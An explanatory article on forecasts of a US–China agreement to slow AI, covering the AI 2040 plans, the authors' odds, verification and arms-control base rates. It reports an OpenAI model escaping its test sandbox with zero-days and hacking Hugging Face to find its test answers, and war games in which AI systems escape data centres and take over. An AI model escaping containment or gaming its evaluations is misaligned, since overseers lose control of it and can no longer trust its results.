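Plans B, C+ and C are unilateral slowdowns, though they can begin with diplomacy. In Plan C's story, the president spends a year talking to company heads, China and other governments, but the talks fail because the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors to its data centres. The leading company then reluctantly pauses, and resumes when its competitors catch up. In Plan B's story, the United States refuses foreign inspections, and the rivalry escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage.

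Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a government could choose Plan B, C or D at the outset or fall back on one of them after trying to negotiate. The odds of a verified slowdown are therefore the odds that negotiations succeed. A president could work hard for a deal and still end up in a race, so someone who sees a 40 percent chance that the US government makes a serious offer could consistently see only a 10 percent chance of a deal.

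The letters can cause confusion because Greenblatt (2025) had earlier used them differently, for five plans ordered by how much political will there is for safety. His Plan A also involves strong international cooperation and about ten years of careful development. But in his Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work, and the plan's summary does not mention sabotage. His Plan C relies on a leading company's head start of two to nine months, and in his Plan D a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. Probabilities for "Plan B" in the two schemes are therefore not comparable.

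### The authors' odds

The five authors who gave estimates were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Greenblatt. Hamamoto gives the range of their answers for each plan:

| Plan | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | 3–15% |
| B, sabotage | 8–15% |
| C+, domestic regulation | 8–25% |
| C, spending the lead | 10–20% |
| D, race | 25–50% |
| S, shutdown | Included in "other" |

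Kokotajlo is at the top of the first range. He originally gave the verified slowdown a 15 percent chance, according to the host of the Lawfare interview, where they discussed how he had changed that figure. At least one of Lifland, Larsen, Dean and Greenblatt must therefore have given the 3 percent figure. That is odds of 32 to 1 against the group's own recommendation, compared with a little less than 6 to 1 for Kokotajlo.

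All five consider the race the most likely of the plans. Larsen gives it 50 percent, Kokotajlo and Dean 30 each, Greenblatt 28 and Lifland 25. Everyone but Larsen therefore considers it less likely than all the alternatives combined.

The five worked on the same document, so their agreement about the race isn't independent evidence. Their disagreement about the verified slowdown is perhaps more informative, because it persisted despite their collaboration. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates in his comparison of the plans.

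The odds also depend on when AI research becomes fully automated. According to the AI Futures Project, the scenario puts the deal in 2029, a year before automation would otherwise have happened. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo gives a 50 percent chance of automation by the end of 2028, too early for a 2029 deal to prevent it. If the plan could work only in the half of futures where automation comes later, a 15 percent chance overall would mean a 30 percent chance in those futures. Kokotajlo doesn't necessarily believe the 30 percent figure, because an earlier deal could also succeed. But two forecasters with the same opinion of the governments could give quite different odds if one expects automation sooner.

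### Why one range starts at 3 percent and the other at 5

The 80,000 Hours summary of the interview also gives the 5 to 20 percent that Rodriguez and Cox report, as the authors' probability for Plan A "or something like it". Lifland's supplement gives 3 to 15 percent for Plan A. The estimates differ in wording and date, and both differences would tend to make Lifland's higher.

The phrase "or something like it" covers deals that differ from Plan A in some important way. Plan A requires total research transparency, meaning developers publish almost everything about how they train their models. Kokotajlo thinks this is probably the least likely part of the plan. He recalls that some of his co-authors considered it desirable but thought more ordinary auditing might be enough. A slowdown agreed between the United States and China with confidential audits would not meet the definition of Plan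 A but could easily count as something like it.

The probability of Plan A is the probability of a verified slowdown deal multiplied by the probability that such a deal includes total research transparency. Suppose each author thought that three-quarters of such deals would include it. An author who gave Plan A 3 percent would then give a verified slowdown deal 4 percent, and an author who gave Plan A 15 percent would give such a deal 20 percent. The three-quarters figure is invented, but the example shows that a fairly small change in definition could produce most of the difference between the ranges.

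The date could explain part of the difference at the upper end. 80,000 Hours recorded the interview on 27 and 28 July 2026, more than two weeks after *AI 2040* appeared. Kokotajlo had raised his figure for Plan A to 18 percent by 3 August, when Lawfare recorded its own interview. That is outside the original range and would round to 20. His revision can't explain why the lower end rose from 3 to 5, since he wasn't the author who had said 3. Someone may have rounded that figure to a multiple of five. The two ranges therefore aren't evidence that all the authors became more hopeful in July.

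When Hamamoto checked the supplement on 4 October 2026, it still listed 3 to 15 percent for a deal and Kokotajlo's original 30 percent for the race. It didn't include the changes Kokotajlo had made by August, so quoting it as the authors' current view would understate his odds of a deal and overstate his odds of a race.

### Adding up the slower branches

A low figure for Plan A is compatible with good odds of some kind of slowdown. The lowest figures that any author gave to Plans A, B, C+ and C add up to

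3 + 8 + 8 + 10 = 29 percent.

Each author's total for these four plans must be at least this high, because no author gave a lower figure for any of them. The true totals are probably higher, since one person is unlikely to have given the lowest answer every time. Kokotajlo's total is at least 41 percent, because he gave Plan A 15 percent.

Each author's odds for the race then limit how much can be left for "other":

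| Author | Race | Plans A, B, C+ and C together | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen | 50% | At least 29% | At most 21% |
| Kokotajlo, before his revision | 30% | At least 41% | At most 29% |
| Dean | 30% | At least 29% | At most 41% |
| Greenblatt | 28% | At least 29% | At most 43% |
| Lifland | 25% | At least 29% | At most 46% |

The midpoints of the published ranges give rough totals of 52 percent for the four slower plans and 37.5 percent for the race, which leaves about 10 percent for "other". Nobody gave this set of answers, and with only five people, a midpoint can be far from the average. Still, the midpoints suggest that the group as a whole thinks some slowdown is more likely than a race at nearly full speed.

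"Other" includes the shutdown, an agreed slowdown that would last longer than anything in Plans B or C. It may also include Lifland's Plan E, a race in which developers spend less than 1 percent of their resources on safety, and other deals with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a range of deals is possible and that the group chose two to highlight. Because "other" can include both the most cautious policies and the most reckless one, adding all of it to the odds of slowing down would be wrong.

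Kokotajlo originally gave Plan A 15 percent and can have given "other" at most 29 percent. His odds of any agreed slowdown could therefore have been anywhere from 15 to 44 percent, depending on how much of "other" he assigned to shutdowns and different deals. He says in the 80,000 Hours interview that any major deal with China seems unlikely, which is consistent with the whole range.

The 29 percent minimum, however, includes some very small slowdowns. A company that delays its work by five weeks and then resumes meets the definition of Plan C. Lifland estimates that Plan C takes only a tenth of a year longer than the race, while domestic regulation adds about six months and Plan A adds five years. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of a race to accept even Plan C's short delay on its own to reduce the risk of extinction, which is consistent with odds of 10 to 20 percent for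 Plan C.

One way to compare the plans is to multiply each plan's probability by the time it would add to the race. The product is that plan's contribution to the expected delay.

| Plan | Time added to the race | Contribution at the lowest odds | Contribution at the highest odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | 5 years | 1.8 months | 9 months |
| B, sabotage | 1 to 2 years | 1 month | 3.6 months |
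| C+, domestic regulation | 6 months | 0.5 months | 1.5 months |
| C, spending the lead | 1.2 months | 0.1 months | 0.2 months |

Plan A at 3 percent adds more expected delay than domestic regulation at 25 percent. The most pessimistic author could therefore consider a verified slowdown by far the least likely of these plans and still expect more extra time from it than from new American rules. The calculation is crude because it treats Lifland's medians as averages and all delay as equally valuable, though a year in which scientists can study how every model was trained is probably worth more than a year gained through sabotage. It also leaves out the shutdown, for which Lifland gives no length.

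The slower branches can also lead into one another, since Kokotajlo now considers domestic regulation a more plausible first step than a deal with China. Hamamoto reports that in August 2026 the group proposed four kinds of domestic rules. The first would temporarily pause improvements to the most advanced systems. The second would require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power to serve customers and do open safety research. The third would bar companies from using their newest models to automate AI research, and the fourth would set a maximum level of risk that outside assessors would enforce.

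If Congress passed such rules in 2027 and China matched them in 2029, a forecaster could count the result as either C+ or Plan A. The published odds of 8 to 25 percent for C+ may therefore include some routes to an agreement that a reader looking only at Plan A would miss.

### Kokotajlo's revision after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing it. It used zero-days, which are previously unknown security flaws, and then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to its test. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo treats the incident as a real case of lost control that combined kinds of behaviour researchers had already seen separately.

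Kokotajlo then changed his odds. Kevin Frazier, who hosted the Lawfare interview, listed the new figures and linked them to the incident, and Kokotajlo did not correct him.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown | 15% | 18% |
| Race | 30% | 20% |
| Everything else | 55% | 62% |

Kokotajlo lowered his probability of a race by ten percentage points but raised that of a verified slowdown by only three. The other seven went to the remaining possibilities, such as sabotage, domestic regulation or a shutdown. If there was no race, he gave a verified slowdown a 15/70, or 21 percent, chance before the revision and an 18/80, or 22.5 percent, chance after it. He had become much more confident that someone would slow down, but only slightly more confident that the slowdown would take the form he recommends.

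Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a probability in response to evidence, shows how weak the evidence for a deal was in his eyes. It can be written as

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Kokotajlo's odds of a verified slowdown went from 15/85 to 18/82, a ratio of about 1.24. He was in effect treating the news as 24 percent more probable in a future with the plan than in one without it. A co-author who started at 3 percent and judged the news in the same way would have moved only to 3.7 percent. Incidents of this strength would not soon bring the authors together, and it would take eight of them to raise 3 percent to about 15.

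After *AI 2040* appeared, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the letter was very encouraging, especially because OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. Until recently, he said, the companies' stated plan had been to race. The letter may explain the fall in his odds of a race better than the hack does, since it bears directly on what the companies are willing to accept, but his two sets of figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

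Hamamoto also lists two later developments, an essay of 12 September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Kokotajlo's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Kokotajlo told the senators that leading companies were using about half of their computing power for AI research and development. He argued that cutting this to about 10 percent would slow the race considerably. Congress could adopt this proposal for American companies without waiting for Beijing. If it made a slowdown more likely, much of the increase would at first be in the odds of a slowdown through domestic regulation.

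### Outside forecasts

Forecasters outside the project have mostly been asked about broader or easier events. The LEAP panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI model by 2030. That is more than three times the highest original figure for Plan A, but the two forecasts hardly conflict because they concern different events.

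Any one of the three governments could make LEAP's event happen. If they decided independently, a 21 percent chance for each would give about a 50 percent chance that at least one would act. Their decisions are not independent, because they watch one another, so each would need a somewhat higher chance to produce the same total. A deal between the United States and China would need both governments to agree, and LEAP's list does not include China.

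A restriction on release may also do little to slow development. A company that can't sell a model may still use it internally to build the next one, and *AI 2040* describes this kind of automated research as its main concern. A government can also restrict release quickly and without a treaty. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo recalls that the Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of Anthropic's Claude, because it feared that users could get around the model's safeguards. A forecaster could therefore be nearly certain of some restriction on release by 2030 and still give an agreed slowdown a 3 percent chance.

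Journalists have reacted to the plan without giving odds. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. This sounds more dismissive than *AI 2040*, but calling a plan a fairy tale could mean giving it a 5 percent chance or a 0.1 percent chance, and 5 percent would be consistent with *AI 2040*.

### What happened in the war games

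The AI Futures Project also has evidence from about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most begin a few months before AI research becomes fully automated and cover about a year in six or seven turns. The organisers ask players to do what they think their government or company would realistically do. Kokotajlo describes the results to 80,000 Hours from memory, so his counts are approximate.

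In most games, the United States and China never agree to stop. In quite a few, they suddenly cooperate on a worldwide shutdown, often after an AI system has escaped from its data centre, but by then it is usually too late. Three or four games ended in much the same way. An international group had shut down most of the world's data centres and was working out how to proceed safely, while one or both of the great powers secretly ran a small project on smuggled chips and a rogue AI moved between ordinary computers to avoid the police. These games ran out of time before it was clear who would win.

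Those three or four games are about 3 or 4 percent of the total, which is close to the lowest odds for Plan A only by coincidence. The games start late and under great pressure, whereas Plan A begins before the crisis. The players also know the event is about dangerous AI, and nobody loses an election or a company by shutting down the data centres. The games are better evidence that an agreement could come late, after a period of racing. If "race" means the policy in force in early 2029, the 25 to 50 percent odds of a race include some futures in which governments eventually make a deal.

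About ten other games began with the United States and China having already agreed informally to try something like Plan A. These went much better on average. But in roughly two of them, the governments limited computing power without making research public, and safety work made little progress. A new American administration then removed the limits, development sped up, and misaligned AI systems took over. Ten or so games are far too few to reliably estimate how often such deals would fail. But if one in five did, a 15 percent chance of a deal would mean a 12 percent chance of a lasting one.

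## Why forecasters doubt a US–China agreement

A lasting agreement to slow AI requires at least five things. While there is still time to act, leaders must accept that the danger is serious. The United States must propose a deal, and China must accept it. Each country must be able to verify that the other is complying, and the deal must hold long enough to be useful. A forecaster can think each of these fairly likely and still give all five together a very low probability.

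### Accepting the danger in time

In September 2026 neither the US nor the Chinese government publicly treated the danger from AI as a reason to slow down. Donald Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Asked about calls for a slowdown, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and think time is on their side.

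Officials in both countries have nevertheless acknowledged the risk, though that is much easier than making concessions to reduce it. Mint also reports that China's internet regulator had updated its AI safety framework, which stresses monitoring whether the technology is moving beyond human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named runaway AI as one of two key risks before Trump met Xi Jinping in May 2026, according to QOSHE's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026).

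Kokotajlo argues that leaders could want a deal even if they never worry about losing control of AI. A president might fear that the head of an AI company will use superintelligence to seize power. Either government might fear that a rival on the verge of permanent defeat will start a war. He thinks these reasons should persuade almost everyone except the few who expect to win such a struggle, but concedes that those few include presidents and chief executives.

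In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman objects that the scenario treats Chinese disagreement as a lack of information. He doubts that convincing China's leaders of the risks would be enough, because they might fully understand them and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under international inspection.

Leaders could also change their minds too late, as they often did in the AI Futures Project's war games. To lead to an agreement, an incident has to be alarming enough to change policy but mild enough to leave time for negotiations.

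### The bargaining problem

Even if both governments fear a catastrophe, they still have to agree on who will be ahead after a deal. Friedman argues that Washington would probably not accept a deal that gave China access to American research and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the two governments are negotiating over how powerful China's AI will be at the end of the slowdown, as a percentage of America's. China will accept no less than 90 percent, and the United States no more than 75. No figure satisfies both, so there is no bargaining range. Now suppose each becomes worried enough about a catastrophe to concede ten percentage points. China's minimum falls to 80 and the American maximum rises to 85, so both would accept any figure from 80 to 85. Better inspections alone wouldn't have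 closed the original gap, because they only show whether each side is keeping to terms both have accepted.

Kokotajlo answers that Plan A offers China a trade. Developers publish their research, which gives up the US lead in algorithms, and in return the deal locks in some of the US advantage in computing power. He calls publishing the research a serious concession to China and a reason China might accept. If either government finds the terms unfair, negotiators can add or remove concessions, and he has no strong opinion about the final balance.

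Negotiating over several things at once can create a bargaining range if the two sides value them differently. However, Kokotajlo also reassures American critics that China is probably getting the algorithms anyway, because security at the companies is poor. If so, the United States would lose little by publishing them, but China would also gain little, so American negotiators would have to offer something else.

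Astral Codex Ten also argues that China should accept because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie, though a deal that locks in an American advantage in computing power is not quite a tie. Friedman adds that the Chinese Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, so it may not want to depend on such a deal even if China is behind.

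Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going well. He expects China to become interested once it realises that it can't catch up. Evidence of a growing American lead could therefore make China more willing to negotiate and the United States less so.

A president who wanted a deal could not carry it out alone, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. Friedman objects that Plan A assumes the American government can command industry as China's does, and that China will be as open to auditors as America is. A possible reply is that governments acquire unusual powers in emergencies, but an emergency seems less likely to make the Chinese government transparent.

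The dispute over Dario Amodei's September essay shows how the bargaining problem can arise before negotiations begin. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that the industry must slow down, but he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He wanted the United States to keep its lead, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". A Chinese reader could agree with everything Amodei wrote about safety and still see no reason to accept those terms.

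Arms control doesn't necessarily have a good reputation in Beijing either. In an account on QOSHE, Mark Beall describes telling a Chinese counterpart how the United States and the Soviet Union gradually built up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Verification and covert projects

Verification looks more promising because advanced AI depends on large numbers of specialised chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that only a few companies design these chips and a few factories make them. Most of the chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors could trace many of the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way.

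Friedman points out that the project's own assessment describes core parts of the verification work as not started or not on track. Yet the scenario goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. The two governments would also have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and each other's initial declarations. Each would worry that the other was using inspections to spy.

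Kokotajlo replies that a deal could begin without any new technology. Inspectors could visit data centres and confirm that the chips are switched off. This would be expensive, because idle chips can't serve customers, but he thinks a crash programme could get monitored data centres running in six to 18 months. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

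Smuggling could be a bigger obstacle. American export controls have led to a black market in chips, and the Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips are. Kokotajlo imagines a case in which both governments sincerely want a deal, but it fails because China can't account for the missing chips and the United States assumes China has hidden them. He therefore favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

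A government could also cheat by secretly gathering some of the undeclared chips. The paper models a covert Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric power station, calculating how much electricity it would need and how quickly its AI would improve. It estimates that the project would have at most about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal. It gives the project about a 10 percent chance of producing AI that outperforms the top human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it.

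The AI Futures Project concludes from similar odds that a covert project wouldn't be worth trying. That depends on what the government stands to gain and lose. If a project has probability p of success, brings a gain G if it succeeds and costs L if it fails, it is worth trying when

p × G > (1 − p) × L.

If cheating on an agreement has a 10 percent chance of success, it is worth the risk only when the gain is more than nine times the loss from failure. A government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent supremacy might think the gain is that large, particularly if it suspects the other side is cheating too. It would be more strongly deterred if failure meant losing most of its AI industry.

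Covert projects make an agreement harder to enforce, but the faster they could succeed, the more dangerous a race without an agreement would be. Kokotajlo notes that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, companies with vastly more computing power could do it in months if there were no deal.

### How long an agreement would hold

*AI 2040* is much less confident that a deal would last than that inspectors could catch a covert project. According to Friedman, it puts the chance of the deal collapsing or being seriously damaged in its first decade at about 48 percent. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 6 percent a year, or 28 percent over five years and 73 percent over twenty. This risk is one reason *AI 2040* opposes waiting indefinitely.

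The risk of the deal breaking down would vary, and would probably rise after an American election, for example, or during a war over Taiwan. Kokotajlo expects each country to have stronger reasons to stay in the deal as its economy comes to depend more on AI that it would lose if the deal failed. But a late breakdown would be more dangerous because both countries would have built many more data centres, so AI progress that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033.

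The proposed remedy is called "mutually assured compute destruction". New chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Each country could also build data centres where the other could easily seize them, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new computing power without attacking its home territory.

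In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host relays an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson. A country that destroys its rival's data centres should expect to lose its own, and by then its economy might depend on them. A cheating government could therefore gamble that nobody will retaliate. Friedman sees the opposite danger, that vulnerable data centres would tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm. Kokotajlo wants the consequences to be severe enough that governments would attack only as a last resort. He admits they might hesitate if an American president announced that alignment was solved and resumed the race.

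Davidson suggests instead banning new data centres and allowing algorithms to improve. AI progress would then be less explosive if the agreement broke down, because data centres take time to build. Kokotajlo considers this reasonable, but he prefers to limit algorithms because nobody can uninvent them.

If a deal has a 15 percent chance of being reached and a 48 percent risk of then failing within a decade, the chance of getting one that lasts the decade is only about 8 percent. Even a deal that failed after six years could give researchers that time to work on alignment.

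### A worked example

The five conditions can be combined with the chain rule. Each probability below assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. The numbers are invented for illustration, although the last is close to the authors' estimate.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders accept the danger in time | 0.5 | 50% |
| The United States proposes a deal | 0.4 | 20% |
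| China accepts | 0.5 | 10% |
| Both can verify compliance | 0.6 | 6% |
| The deal holds long enough | 0.5 | 3% |

The 3 percent result matches the lowest odds that any *AI 2040* author gave Plan A, even though no single step looks hopeless. If each step had a probability of 0.7, the result would be 17 percent, near the top of the published ranges. Two forecasters who differ only moderately about each step could therefore disagree almost sixfold about the outcome. A forecaster who counts a deal as soon as it is working would give odds of 6 percent instead of 3.

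This calculation is vulnerable to the multiple-stage fallacy, because the same event could make every step more likely. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a serious AI incident that frightens both governments. If it happens, each step has a probability of 0.75, and if it doesn't, each has a probability of 0.35. The chance of a lasting deal is then

0.3 × 0.75⁵ + 0.7 × 0.35⁵ = 0.071 + 0.004 = 0.075, or 7.5 percent.

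A forecaster who averaged the two cases first would give each step a probability of 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.47. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 2.3 percent, less than a third of the correct answer. It is wrong to keep using 0.47 after a step succeeds, because each success makes it more likely that the incident has happened. The probability of the next step should therefore rise each time, reaching 0.71 by the fifth.

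In this example, about 95 percent of the lasting deals follow an incident, so the forecast depends heavily on how likely an incident is. Raising that chance from 30 to 60 percent would raise the chance of a deal to about 14 percent. The forecast also depends on whether an incident would help at every step. If a Chinese AI system attacked American hospitals, for example, the United States might demand sanctions instead of negotiations. The Hugging Face hack raised Kokotajlo's odds of a verified slowdown by only three percentage points.

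Some influences push the steps in opposite directions, and ignoring them makes the estimate too high. Suppose the American lead is equally likely to look large or small. If it looks large, the United States proposes a deal with probability 0.2 and China would accept with probability 0.8. If it looks small, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. The averages are 0.4 and 0.5, as in the table, and their product is 20 percent. But the chance that both agree is only

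0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.14, or 14 percent.

The chance of a lasting deal falls from 3 to 2.1 percent if the other steps are unchanged. A forecaster has to consider both kinds of influence, and there is no general rule about which is stronger.

### Ngo's objections

The five steps describe only one route to a slowdown, in which two rivals negotiate a large deal because neither will hold back alone. Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise *AI 2040* and write up his remaining objections, thinks this framing is misleading. He expects AI to cause serious political disruption in both countries well before superintelligence arrives, and this disruption to make their leaders cautious.

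Ngo expects Republicans and Democrats in the United States to fear that the other side will use AI against them. He expects China's Communist Party to worry about its control over the population, though he accepts that surveillance and censorship could strengthen that control. He notes that domestic conflicts preoccupied Americans even at the height of the Cold War, and he sees no strong reason to expect fear of a foreign rival to outweigh such conflicts this time.

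Ngo also worries that talk of a race could help cause one. He compares such talk to the mathematician John von Neumann's support for a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, which rested on abstract reasoning about how rivals must behave. The two superpowers muddled through without such a war. If safety advocates tell officials that only a fully verified treaty can work, officials may dismiss simpler forms of restraint as naive.

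Kokotajlo largely accepts this criticism. He told 80,000 Hours that the scenario is too "DC-brained", because it assumes that America can't regulate AI until other countries do the same. He now prefers to start with domestic regulation, partly because China is more likely to take a request to regulate AI seriously if the American government has already made sacrifices of its own. Chinese developers also copy many American ideas, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. He estimates that requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers might slow progress by 25 to 50 percent.

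This route could raise the odds of an agreed slowdown because it replaces one large bargain with a series of smaller decisions. It could also produce two separate national slowdowns that don't count as an agreement. A forecaster who accepts Ngo's argument might therefore become much more hopeful about restraint but barely change her odds of a treaty. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, defends the race framing by saying that people in Washington do think this way.

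Ngo's other main objection is to what he calls selective optimism. He describes *AI 2040* as an optimistic forecast, which leaves out both implausible and undesirable events, so readers can't easily tell whether it includes something because it seemed desirable or because nothing better seemed feasible. In the scenario, for example, control passes to AI systems in 2040, while Ngo would prefer a far slower handover. He fears that presenting a plan as the best realistic option will make more cautious ones seem politically impossible.

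Kokotajlo agrees that the scenario could have been clearer about this. A reader who mistakes a recommended event for a predicted one will think an agreement is more likely than the authors do. Someone who mistakes a concession to realism for a fixed limit may think stronger agreements are impossible.

### Reasons to think the low odds are too low

The response to COVID-19 is good evidence that frightened leaders can change their minds quickly, but weaker evidence that two rivals can reach an agreement. At the start of 2020, few people expected Western governments to order most of their citizens to stay at home, or the US Congress to spend trillions of dollars supporting people who couldn't work. Both happened that spring, but each government could impose a lockdown without verifying that other countries had done the same.

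Support within the AI industry also grew quickly in 2026. The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, considers it strong evidence that support for preventing a catastrophe is greater than people had thought. He also praises its careful wording, which calls for preparing the tools to slow AI rather than slowing it immediately. That wording probably attracted more signatures, but it also means that people could sign without supporting a slowdown.

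The signatories disagree about what should happen next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive.

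Company leaders have gone further in public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials and that his company had helped shape the letter's language (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic also welcomed the agreement on developing tools to slow AI (Gold, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once one understands the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). That month, Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

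These statements could weaken one important source of American opposition. The companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might be safer if everyone slowed down, but each fears falling behind if it slows down alone. A rule that applies to all of them removes much of that fear. A company can therefore race today and still support a binding agreement without contradicting itself.

American lawmakers are also taking more interest. In a letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urge the companies to agree on a pacing framework and set it up immediately. Members of Congress have proposed several bills to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. Such laws might later give American negotiators something to offer China.

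The two governments have also begun to talk about AI. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, then called for the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026). Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

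### Reasons to think they are too high

None of these diplomatic steps restricts AI development. A channel for reporting incidents still lets each government train whatever AI systems it likes. The military understanding requires little sacrifice if neither government wants a machine to start a war on its own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A slowdown would need far more intrusive checks on a technology that both countries consider vital to their economies.

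Cooperation has also not reduced the competition. Four days before Bessent described the military understanding, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead and that the understanding had nothing to do with competition. *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (Hass, 2026) argues that China is focusing on strengthening its long-term position rather than securing breakthroughs with Trump. If both governments regard small agreements as part of a long rivalry, they are weak evidence that a large agreement will follow.

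The growing support among American executives may have no equivalent in China. Mint reports that senior figures in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown on safety grounds. Some American support may also disappear once a proposal has specific terms. An executive who sincerely favours international coordination may still oppose publishing the company's research or admitting Chinese inspectors.

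Other countries could also block or delay an agreement. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are all important to chipmaking and would want something in return for their cooperation. He considers worldwide participation a separate political problem that the authors mostly assume away. Adding it to the worked example as a sixth step with a probability of 0.8 would lower the result from 3 to 2.4 percent.

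Friedman thinks some cooperation is possible. He would start with crisis hotlines, limited inspections of civilian data centres and shared tests for dangerous abilities, and treat something like Plan A as a distant goal. The incident channel fits this approach well. But building trust this way could take many years, and Kokotajlo sees an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

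## What past arms control and technology restraint suggest

A forecaster who doesn't trust her own guesses about what the US and China will do can start from history instead. She chooses past cases that resemble an AI agreement, counts how often they succeeded, and adjusts that rate for the ways in which AI differs. The estimate depends heavily on which cases she chooses and how she defines success. The same five treaties can yield an estimate of 14 percent or 86 percent, depending on the definition.

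### Counting successes and failures

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what governments did, with or without a treaty. About 25 of the 41 attempts with known outcomes (61 percent) succeeded and lasted, though a few cases are borderline. Six attempts failed, six worked only for a time, and four had mixed results.

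By that count, an AI agreement would be more likely than not. But the list includes bans on weapons on the moon and on weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect, which required governments to give up very little. Scharre and Lamberth think a weapon's military value matters most in whether countries want to restrict it, and advanced AI could be extremely valuable.

Five entries cover treaties that limited the main forces of major rivals: the naval treaties between the world wars, the nuclear treaties from SALT (the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) to New START, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. All five sets of limits have lapsed or collapsed, but each set held for more than ten years.

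With so few cases, an estimate of 0 or 100 percent would be far too confident. A traditional correction, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of success after s successes in n cases as (s + 1) / (n + 2).

| Reference class | Meaning of success | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All limits with a known outcome | Restraint lasted | 25 of 41 | 60% |
| Limits on major rivals' main forces | Limits still work today | 0 of 5 | 14% |
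| The same five | Limits held for ten years | 5 of 5 | 86% |
| US–China nuclear talks, 2020 and 2023 | Talks produced a limit | 0 of 2 | 25% |

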